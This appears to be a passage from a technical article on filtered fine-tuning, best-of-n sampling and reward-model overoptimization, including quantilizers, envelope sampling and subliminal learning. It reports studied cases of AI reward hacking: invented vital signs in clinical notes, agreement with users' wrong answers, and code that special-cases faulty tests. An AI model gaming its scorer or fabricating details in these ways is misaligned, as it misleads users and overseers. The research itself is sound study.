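where a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the best n were 100, at 3.6 nats, the gain would vanish only at 14.5 nats, or an n of about five million. Best-of-n therefore goes wrong slowly, and a developer who moderately overshoots the peak loses little.

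Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between a and the slope of the small model's own scores to ordinary noise, as in the normal case above, and b mostly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so a better policy did not make the reward model safer to use.

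These curves don't directly show what fraction of samples to keep. The experiments did not include a fixed cut-off, and divergence from the original model is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n did for the same effect. Both scorers were also reward models of the same family, so they may have shared errors that people would have noticed. But a similar gap did appear with human raters in the ReST experiments, where a second batch of samples raised the reward but not the ratings.

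In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models to find out how the peak depends on the reward model's training data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each one, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward.

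That peak grew very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 raises it about as much as going from 6,000 to 85,000. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% when noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The peaks are somewhat higher than a developer could expect to reach, because Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find the best n, which a developer can't do.

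Their theory suggests how far to tighten the cut-off. For normally distributed quality, the theory puts the divergence that M comparisons can support between ln(p√M) and ln(pM), apart from constants, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so this doesn't give a specific cut-off. But a filter that keeps a share q of samples has a divergence of ln(1/q), so ten times as many comparisons should allow q to be three to ten times smaller.

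### A limit on rare failures

Even with an unreliable scorer, a cut-off limits how much more common a rare failure can become. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the action with the highest score. The training target of filtered fine-tuning is a quantilizer whose trusted distribution is the model at the start of the round.

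The limit follows from the definition of the target, in which no response is more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(y) is the harm that response y does, and is never negative, then

average harm after filtering = Σ π_q(y | x) c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π(y | x) c(y).

A failure that occurs in 0.1% of the model's responses therefore occurs in at most 1% of the target's responses when q = 0.1, and at most 10% when q = 0.01. The glitches in the example above reach this limit because they all pass the cut-off. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes, quantilizing is also the best strategy that keeps to such a limit.

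Other selection rules can increase rare failures more than a reward threshold does. Beirami and colleagues prove a formula for best-of-n sampling which implies that no response becomes more than n times as likely. Choosing the best of ten responses can therefore make a rare failure up to ten times as common, while keeping the top quarter can make it at most four times as common, at about the same divergence.

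Exponential weighting has no such fixed limit, because the weight grows with the size of the error. With β = 1 and no glitches, it would move the model less than keeping the top half does. If the glitches were present, they would make up about 96% of its target, compared with 0.2% when the filter keeps the top half. Softer selection is safer when the scorer makes many small errors, but a few enormous errors make a hard cut-off the safer choice.

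When a verifier selects the samples, hard prompts act like strict cut-offs, because few responses pass and a larger share of those are flawed. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of flawed responses. The flawed share of accepted responses is then about 1% on a prompt that the model solves half the time, but about half on a prompt that it solves 1% of the time. Responses that reach the correct answer through wrong reasoning can enter the training set this way.

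The bound doesn't help with common failures. If 20% of responses are flawed, a tenfold limit allows every selected response to be flawed. The bound also limits only how much more common a behaviour can become, so a filter can completely remove a valuable behaviour that the scorer ranks low. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that quantilizing may have no guarantee if the scorer misses benefits as well as harms.

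More importantly, the bound applies to the target, which a fine-tuned model may not match. A model that learns from a few invented statistics in reports could start inventing them elsewhere. Carey tested this gap on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaws, for example by trapping the pinball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Networks trained only on the highest-scoring human demonstrations avoided the worst exploits and beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But on two of the tasks, they did somewhat worse than networks trained on every demonstration. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may explain part of the result, since there were only 380 pinball demonstrations and the strictest filter, which kept 1%, left about four.

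Repeated rounds also weaken the limit, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. Two rounds at q = 0.1 can make a failure 100 times as common, raising its rate from 0.1% to 10%. After three rounds the limit reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the protection, a developer would have to measure failures again after each round.

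### Envelope sampling

Measuring failures and correcting the scorer both need trustworthy labels, which are expensive, so it matters which responses the experts see. Developers often show them ordinary samples from the current model. A scorer can be right about nearly all of these and badly wrong about a rare kind of response that training will then make common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose choosing the responses by a method they call envelope sampling:

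1. Train a copy of the model against the current scorer, flaws included.
2. Draw responses from this copy, and calculate the probability that the copy gives to each.
3. Accept or reject each response at random, with a higher chance of acceptance for those that the copy finds less probable.
4. Have experts label the accepted responses, and use the labels to correct the scorer.
5. Go back to the original model and train it against the corrected scorer.

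The name comes from the envelope, the distribution that the third step produces. Suppose the true reward lies within some distance of the current scorer. Each possible correction of the scorer would lead to a different trained model. The envelope gives each response the highest probability that any of these models would give it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing responses has better worst-case coverage of these models.

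If s is the probability of a response under the copy, the envelope multiplies it by

w = 1 / (s + (1 − s) × e^(−σ/β)),

where β is the temperature from before and σ is the most by which the scorer could be wrong about that response relative to the others. The factor is larger for less probable responses. It has to have an upper limit, because otherwise the envelope would spread over every improbable string of text, most of it useless. Sampling draws from the copy and accepts each response with a probability proportional to w.

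In the first experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A larger Qwen3 model scored the notes using a checklist for completeness, and GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for an expert physician. The checklist gave points for recording vital signs, whether or not the transcript contained them. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note contained invented figures for blood pressure (120/80), heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation, and the scorer gave it 18 points out of 18.

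Another model rewrote the checklist after seeing labels for eight notes, which came either from the original model or from the envelope. The table compares the two after further training, averaged over three runs. Quality is the stand-in expert's rating from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs.

| Training updates | Quality, ordinary samples | Quality, envelope | Invented signs, ordinary samples | Invented signs, envelope |
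|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

The original checklist score rose throughout in both cases, so it didn't reveal the problem. There was also no sign of trouble after 32 updates. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes, whose final quality of 0.658 is within the margin of error of the starting value.

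In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected scorer raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the scorer with 256 labels on ordinary samples lowered the rate only to 33.5%, while using 256 labels on samples from the envelope lowered it to 2.1%. Labelling both the right and the wrong answer to all 58 usable questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model, which almost always gave the right answer. Here Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised model exactly instead of training one, so the difference between the two corrected results comes from which samples were labelled.

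Most of the benefit may come from the first two steps. In the clinical experiment, the third step accepted about 80% of the notes, so, as with the quantilizer, it made no note more than 1.25 times as likely. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labelling samples straight from the copy was enough in both experiments. The reweighting helped in simulations where the scorer overrated several rare kinds of response by different amounts. It would also help where the scorer underrates typical responses, because the copy has learned to avoid those responses.

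Neither experiment used filtered fine-tuning, but the idea is easy to apply there and takes less work. The responses that pass the cut-off are already a sample from the training target, so a developer can have experts label some of them without training a copy of the model. After correcting the scorer, the developer can rescore the stored pool and select again without generating new responses.

### Checking the top of the ranking

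The first check is to read the highest-scoring responses. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of responses has only an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200, but if the scorer rates it highly, 200 responses from the top 1% could contain about 20 examples. The aim is to find whatever the scorer might reward in place of quality, such as length, confident tone, agreement with the user or precise details with no source. If a reviewer finds no serious flaw in 60 randomly chosen kept responses, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the kept set have one.

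Reading finds particular faults, and a second scorer can show where the ranking as a whole stops being informative. The developer subtracts each prompt's average reward, divides the pool into bands by the result, draws the same number of responses from each, and has the second scorer rate them without seeing the first score. In the glitch example, an accurate second scorer would give these averages:

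| Band | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% to top 1% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Top 1% to top 0.2% | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Top 0.2% to top 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Quality averages for separate reward bands are more informative than one average for everything above a cut-off. The top 1% averages 2.43 in quality, which looks healthy even though a tenth of those samples are glitches. Discarding the top band as well as the bottom ones is an alternative to loosening the cut-off. Here, keeping only samples in the top 1% but outside the top 0.1% would give an average quality of 2.70, higher than any single cut-off achieves. Real errors seldom separate so neatly, but a ceiling is worth trying when the top band is plainly bad.

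A second score can rise more slowly than the first without anything being wrong. If errors are normally distributed and vary as much as quality does, the second score would rise by half a point for every point of the first, at every level. A change in that slope is the warning sign, and the developer should stop tightening the threshold at the band where the second score levels off or begins to fall. If second scores have a standard deviation of 1, 100 responses per band give a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference between two bands, which is enough to detect a fall of 0.3 but not one of 0.1.

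The comparison works only if the two scorers make different mistakes, so a second reward model trained on the same preference data is a poor choice. People are the best second scorers for open-ended writing if they have the time and source material to check what they read. A rater who saw the clinical note without the transcript would have had no reason to doubt a blood pressure of 120/80.

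## What the model copies along with the good answers

A scorer gives one number to a whole response, but fine-tuning on that response raises the probability of every token in it. So the model learns the response's padding, formatting and mistaken steps along with the steps that led to the high score. Training doesn't use the rejected responses, so the model can't learn from them that the same padding may be just as common in failures.

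### How a filter changes habits

When a model trains on its own responses, Bayes' rule predicts what happens to any habit. On a given prompt,

share of kept responses with the habit = original share × (pass rate with the habit / overall pass rate).

Suppose a model restates the question in 60% of its responses. If restating is unrelated to the pass rate, 60% of the kept responses will restate the question too, and training will leave the habit roughly as it was. But if responses that restate the question pass half the time and the others pass a quarter of the time, 40% of all responses will pass, and 75% of those will restate the question. This happens even if restating does nothing for accuracy and merely tends to appear in the model's more careful responses. Before training, a developer can compare how common a habit is in all responses and in the kept ones to see which habits are overrepresented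 after filtering.

In the coat example, one of the kept responses made a mistake and then corrected it. Training on that response makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Training also has a stronger effect on less probable tokens. The gradient with respect to a token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is one minus the token's probability, so the gradient for a token with a probability of 10% is 90 times as large as for one with 99%. This is true whether the token is the deciding step of a calculation or an odd turn of phrase.

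Models also learn when to stop by copying. The base model in *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) ran into the length limit in 4.3% of its responses. Chaudhry at first left the token that ends a response out of the loss, and that share rose to 36%. With the token included, filtered fine-tuning lowered it to between 2% and 3%. It also raised the share of sampled responses with a clearly marked final answer from 77% to between 82% and 85%.

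Accuracy at a sampling temperature of 1 rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. However, a control model rewarded only for finishing with a marked answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Learning to finish with a marked answer could therefore account for the whole gain.

### Filtered fine-tuning compared with GRPO

Those figures come from a controlled comparison with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

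GRPO can cancel out habits that passes and failures share, because it gives failures negative weight. If two of eight responses pass, each pass gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. An opening phrase common to all eight gets a total weight of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the two passes, and both make the phrase more likely.

Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on an artificial counting task. In a typical problem, the model must take the integers in a given range that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and report the median. One training set had 100 easy problems and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. A third, "curated" set had the 73 mixed-difficulty problems that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. GRPO can learn only from prompts like these, because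 a group whose responses all earn the same reward produces no gradient.

Filtered fine-tuning used 192 samples per prompt, all from the base model. GRPO drew fresh samples at each of 300 steps, for the same total of 19,200 samples on the two larger sets. Chaudhry ran every combination with three random seeds. Chaudhry also made 27 tuning runs for filtered fine-tuning so that poor settings wouldn't hold it back, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. The table gives accuracy in percent on 300 new problems when the model always picks its most probable token. The base model scored 67.3%.

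| Training | Easy set | Mixed set | Curated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

One round of filtered fine-tuning hardly changed the base model's accuracy, so GRPO's lead of 8 to 11 points over the fine-tuned models is about the same as GRPO's gain over the base model. Most of that gain came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of these, the fine-tuned models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. GRPO's responses were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Even if every unfinished response from the fine-tuned model had been correct, GRPO would still have led by 7.8 points on the curated set.

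Neither method taught the model to solve new kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98% at least once, the GRPO models about 96% and the fine-tuned models 94% to 97%. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Chaudhry predicted before training that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but filtered fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one. Running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, so the result shows that curation didn't help, but not that it did harm. GRPO did about equally well with both sets, presumably because uninformative prompts have no effect on its training anyway.

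Resampling from the improved model helped a little. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning scored 3.2 points more than one round, which is about 30% of GRPO's lead on the curated set. Fresher samples may not account for the whole gain, since the three-round version also trained on more examples and for more steps. The rest of GRPO's lead could come from learning from failures, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate, or GRPO's extra samples on this set.

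The balance between prompts may matter too. Chaudhry didn't cap the number of correct responses per prompt, and only 595 of the 7,961 responses kept from the mixed set were for hard problems. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that a more even division would have helped on hard problems, where GRPO gained most. GRPO also used more compute, with 27 GPU-hours of training per mixed-set arm against 7 for the chosen fine-tuning settings, not counting the tuning runs or the initial sampling.

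Other researchers have found the two methods much closer. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which trains only on well-rewarded samples, was competitive with GRPO. Chaudhry reports that Samineni and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO reduces to a form of repeated filtered fine-tuning under common assumptions, and that they got comparable results from a version that uses both correct and incorrect samples.

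These studies drew new samples from the current model at every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems available. Chaudhry instead fine-tuned models with several passes over samples from at most 100 prompts, so the two sets of results are compatible. Chaudhry's comparison covers only one model and one family of tasks. It is good evidence against relying on a single batch from a few prompts, but it doesn't show that GRPO beats a filtered method with many prompts and new samples at each iteration.

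### Training without a filter

If a developer keeps every sample, the expected gradient is zero, so the model should not change. In the *daVinci-Agency* ablation, however, unfiltered training halved the average score. The table shows where scores dropped.

| Benchmark | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
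| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |

The model had generated its records by working through chains of up to five related software changes, carrying the code from each stage into the next. A second copy of the model scored each result against the real change, gave feedback for up to three attempts, and discarded records that stayed below 0.8.

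With the paper's listed settings, training on 1,181 records would have taken only about 37 updates. Such a large fall in so few steps looks more like a consistent push in one direction than random drift, which would mean that the records differed in some way from the model's ordinary output. Differences between the sampling and testing software can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered records came from the same software and didn't cause the same damage. Records of repeated failed repairs on broken code are a more likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

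Random drift can do serious harm over a longer run. One of Chaudhry's controls used GRPO with a coin-toss reward. The reward didn't depend on the response, so its expected gradient was also zero. Accuracy still fell from 67.3% to 47.7% after 300 steps, though this was a single run. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so it keeps moving the parameters even when the gradient is pure noise.

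Unfiltered training on a much larger sample did little harm and brought small gains. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch et al., 2026) trained BAGEL, a model that writes a short plan before drawing an image, on 357,300 of its own plans and images, about 300 times as many examples as in the *daVinci-Agency* ablation. BAGEL's score rose from 0.78 to 0.79 for following simple prompts and from 0.206 to 0.219 on a reasoning test, but fell from 0.70 to 0.68 for world knowledge.

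The variety of the model's images fell much further, from 0.209 to 0.143, when it was trained on unfiltered generated samples. Filtering those samples first lowered it to 0.134, so most of the loss came from training on generated samples rather than from filtering them. The sampling settings may be responsible, since image generators commonly use settings that favour clear, typical images over varied ones.

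Sampling settings can also explain why unfiltered training sometimes helps. Chaudhry's base model was right 67.3% of the time when it always picked its most probable token, but only 42.5% of the time at a temperature of 1. Training it on its own most probable responses, including the wrong ones, would probably make it much more accurate at a temperature of 1 without teaching it any new arithmetic. A developer who reports a gain from unfiltered data should therefore compare the trained model with the original model at the original's best sampling settings.

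### Sampling with one prompt and training with another

A similar thing happens when developers add an instruction to the prompt for sampling and remove it for training. If s is the instruction, the target's divergence from the model without the instruction is

ln(1/q) + average over kept responses of ln(π(y | x, s) / π(y | x)).

With no filter, the first term is zero but the second remains, so the model learns to behave as if it had received the instruction. This helps when the instruction improves the responses, but it can also teach a behaviour that the filter was supposed to remove.

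Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. They told it to pass the tests no matter what, and it cheated in 28% of its responses by writing code that treated a test's input as a special case. They then sampled ten responses per problem, used a language-model judge to help select honest solutions, and checked the selection by hand for cheats the judge had missed. This left 146 examples of honest code.

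When they trained the model on these examples with the instruction still in the prompt, it cheated less on new problems of the same kind, but when they removed the instruction from the training prompts, it cheated significantly more than before training. Azarbal and colleagues point out that this was nearly as much as after ordinary training on examples that all contained cheating. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to.

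The most likely cause is the reasoning before the code, which the model trained on even though the filter judged only the code. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and described one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the reasoning includes the option of adding a condition to get around the faulty test, but the code that follows is correct.

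The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. They made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheat less, but every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. At least part of the effect therefore comes from what the text says, which any model can learn. Azarbal and colleagues did not test this directly by training on the code alone.

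STaR changes the prompt in the same way when it removes its hints before training. Reasoning written with a hint may work backwards from an answer that the model won't have when it is deployed. A developer who uses hints or special instructions should have the filter check the reasoning too, or train with the same prompt that produced the samples.

### Traits that leave no visible sign

A careful reader would notice reasoning about cheating, but a model can also pass on traits through data that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct one copy of a model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They filter out everything except correctly formatted numbers and train a second copy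 on the rest, without the instruction. The second copy may then name cats as its favourite animal.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model until it mentioned owls in every answer about animals. They had it produce 30,000 number sequences, kept only those made up of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers, while the original had mentioned them in none of 300. They then used each new copy's numbers to train the next, and the tenth copy still mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers. These figures may be too high, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting models for producing many usable sequences.

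The filter fails because it checks one response at a time, and the trait can be a slight shift across thousands of them. Suppose the owl-loving model writes a certain number 1.2% of the time and the original model writes it 1.0% of the time. A response with eight numbers gives on average only 0.0015 nats of evidence about which model wrote it, far too little for any filter to use. But 10,000 responses give about 15 nats, enough to favour the right model by a factor of about four million.

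*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on small models. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained when resampled number sequences replaced the real ones. Much of the signal must therefore lie in the general statistics of the numbers, so deleting a few suspicious sequences would not remove it.

The effect seems to need a teacher and a student that started from the same weights or behave very alike. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that how a preference happens to affect unrelated outputs depends on the network's internal structure, so only a student with nearly the same structure can pick up the preference from the shift in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two models started from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any data can't move the student away from the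 teacher, as measured by the loss that produced the teacher's trait.

Self-training meets this condition better than almost any other method. But when the same version of a model writes the samples and trains on them, it has no difference to pass on except what the filter selects. The risk arises when developers use a later version to generate data for an earlier one, as Tencent's teams did for their robotics model and as happens in any method that restarts each round from the base model. If the later version has picked up a bias, filtering its responses for quality may not keep the earlier version from learning it.

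There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition, called its rank, must fall within a middle range, and the best value differs between animals. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead. They also found no effect with Llama 3.1, or for dolphins with Qwen.

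Whether a copied trait appears in a model's answers also depends on testing the model with the same system prompt used in training. At a LoRA rank of 32, a student of a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. Vo and colleagues, who also used LoRA, saw mentions of owls fall to zero in the tenth copies when they removed the system prompt, although the models' internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving models. Tests for an unwanted trait should therefore include the exact prompt format used in training, because a clean result under another format may be misleading.

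### Own responses and forgetting

Despite these risks, a model's own responses have an advantage as training data because fitting them requires little change to the model. The target distribution for the top tenth of responses is only 2.3 nats from the original model. A teacher's distribution can be much further away. For example, if the average log-probability of the teacher's tokens is 0.1 nats lower under the student than under the teacher, the two distributions are 50 nats apart on 500-token responses.

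*RL's Razor* found that a model's KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets of its earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning forgets less than ordinary supervised fine-tuning because, among the policies that solve the new task, it tends to find one close to the original. Filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples should share this advantage, but each additional pass over an old batch reduces it.

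Chaudhry's models showed no forgetting on GSM8K. The base model scored 88.0%, the fine-tuned models 91% to 92%, and the GRPO models about 93%. But GSM8K is a weak test of forgetting here, because its problems are close to the counting task and the model rewarded just for marking its answer scored 93.2%. Models can still forget when trained on their own responses. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* also used the model's own best responses, and the "tax" in its title is the loss of abilities in such training.

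*daVinci-Agency* directly compares agent records from different sources. All the fine-tuned models in the table started from GLM-4.6, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training records | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.441 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, software tasks | 66,000 | 0.373 |
| Claude and other models, questions about code | 59,939 | 0.281 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and others | 260 | 0.436 |
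| GLM-4.6 itself, single software changes | 2,786 | 0.315 |
| GLM-4.6 itself, chains of related changes | 239 | 0.475 |

Comparing these training sets can't show how much the source of the records matters, because the sets also differ in size and type of task. The best result came from the model's own records and the worst from other models' records, but 260 records from other models did almost no damage, while 2,786 of GLM-4.6's own did a great deal. A clean test would give the same prompts to the model and to a teacher, filter both sets of responses in the same way, and train on equal numbers from each.

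### Weighting the kept responses

One remedy for the limits of filtered fine-tuning is to update the weight of each example during training. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted version gives each kept response a weight w, the factor by which a recent copy of the model has made that response more or less likely since the start of the round. Their lower bound on the expected reward J then becomes

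J ≥ q × average over kept responses of w × (1 + ln(π_θ / (w × π))).

If every w is 1, this is the ordinary bound. In the earlier example with q = 0.1, the ordinary bound was only 0.33 for a model that had reached the target and always passed. With up-to-date weights, each kept response has w = 10, so the logarithm is zero and the bound is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the true value.

When trained on a published set of curated reasoning examples, this version outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Qin and Springenberg also propose drawing training examples in proportion to their quality scores when those are available.

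The weight of a long response can become very large. If training makes each token 2% more likely, a 1,000-token response becomes about 400 million times as likely, so developers have to limit the weights. The method also favours responses the model is already likely to produce, which could reduce variety.

Another option is to replace the cut-off with weights based on reward. Chen and colleagues multiplied each sample's loss by exp(r/β) with β = 0.2, so a sample one unit higher in normalised reward counts 148 times as much. They compared this with a cut-off of 0.5, which kept 57.1% of the samples. The reward came from a vision model's estimate of the probability that the image matched the prompt. These estimates clustered near 0 and 1, on either side of the cut-off.

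| Training | Simple prompts | Detailed prompts | World knowledge | Text in images | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Reward weighting | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

The cut-off brought no improvement on any of these measures, while reward weighting improved everything except variety. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from how training uses the reward, and that filtering alone is not enough. But their cut-off was very loose. It kept 57.1% of samples, which moves the target by at most 0.56 nats on average. It also treated a sample scoring 0.55 the same as one scoring 0.99, while the weights distinguish sharply between them. A stricter cut-off might have closed much of the gap, but the paper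 doesn't test one.

In their other experiments, the score for text in images depended on which parts of the response they applied the reward to. The score was 0.057 when they weighted only the loss on the written plan, 0.077 when they weighted only the loss on the image, and 0.189 when they weighted both.

Neither importance weights nor reward weights solve the problem of copied habits, because each applies a single weight to the whole response, or to all of its text or all of its image. Padding in a highly weighted response is therefore weighted as heavily as the reasoning beside it.

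### Using the rejected responses

Rejected responses can show the model which habits did not contribute to success, and RIFT, BoNBoN and GRPO all use them in some form. In a 2025 study that Chaudhry describes, Zhu and colleagues tested reinforcing correct samples and penalising incorrect ones separately. Reinforcement alone raised the success rate on a first attempt but lowered the chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts. Penalising alone often did as well as GRPO.

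The second result makes sense given how training moves probability between responses. Reinforcing a correct response takes probability from all other responses, including correct ones that were not in the batch. Penalising a wrong response frees probability for all the alternatives, so it can improve accuracy without making the model settle on one solution. The freed probability can also go to other mistakes, so penalising wrong responses is most promising for models that already answer correctly fairly often.

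Most of the steps in a failed response may be sound. In the coat example, one response used the right method and made a mistake only in the final subtraction. Penalising it discourages the method as well as the mistake, and only passing responses to the same prompt can offset this. A developer who wants to use failures should therefore keep passes and failures from the same prompts and give the two groups equal total weight, as GRPO does. If a prompt has no passes, nothing offsets the penalty on the sound steps, so it is safer to leave its failures out.

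## Repeating the loop and how errors build up

A second round of filtered fine-tuning starts from a better model than the first. More of its samples are good, and some prompts that no earlier sample solved now get a correct response. But the model has also been trained on any errors that the first filter let through. Further rounds can amplify the improvement, the errors or both, and the reward may rise in each case.

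### Three rounds of ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* carefully tests what repetition adds, although its models date from 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind used the paper's method, ReST-EM, to train PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and, separately, on 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per math problem or 64 per programming problem, kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, and fine-tuned the base model on them. The fine-tuned model then generated the samples for the next round.

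On MATH, the largest model scored 41.0% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To test whether more samples alone would do as well, the researchers drew three times as many solutions from the base model and fine-tuned once, which gave 40.3%. Three rounds therefore beat one by 1.6 points with the same number of samples. This is modest evidence because the runs were too expensive to repeat. In another test, a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to chance.

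On APPS, most of the gain came from the first round. The second round lowered scores on APPS and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Performance on the training problems kept rising in both subjects, so the researchers suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as the other training set.

The paper also compared training on the model's solutions with training on human ones, using the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had produced at least one correct solution. The researchers trained one model on one human-written solution per question and another on one randomly chosen correct solution per question from the original model. The second did better. The researchers suggest that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write, which fits the earlier point that such data require less change to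 the model. The comparison excludes the questions the model could not solve, which had only human solutions.

Restarting from the base model every round worked about as well on APPS as continuing from the previous round's model, and much better on HumanEval. Restarting discards the side effects that build up in the weights over thousands of training steps, but the restarted model can still learn the latest model's errors and tendencies, because the latest model generates the new training set.

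### How selection compounds

Suppose that each round keeps the fraction q of responses with the highest reward, that training reproduces its target exactly, and that no two responses have the same reward. After one round, the model gives only responses from its original top q, in their original proportions. The second round keeps the top q of those, which is q × q of the original distribution. After t rounds, the model gives only the top q^t, and its KL divergence from the starting model is t × ln(1/q).

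Best-of-n compounds in the same way. If every round is fitted perfectly, the chance that a response falls below the original model's quantile u is u^n after one round, (u^n)^n = u^(n²) after two and u^(n^t) after t. Five rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 original responses. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round can make the model at most as good as best-of-n from its starting point.

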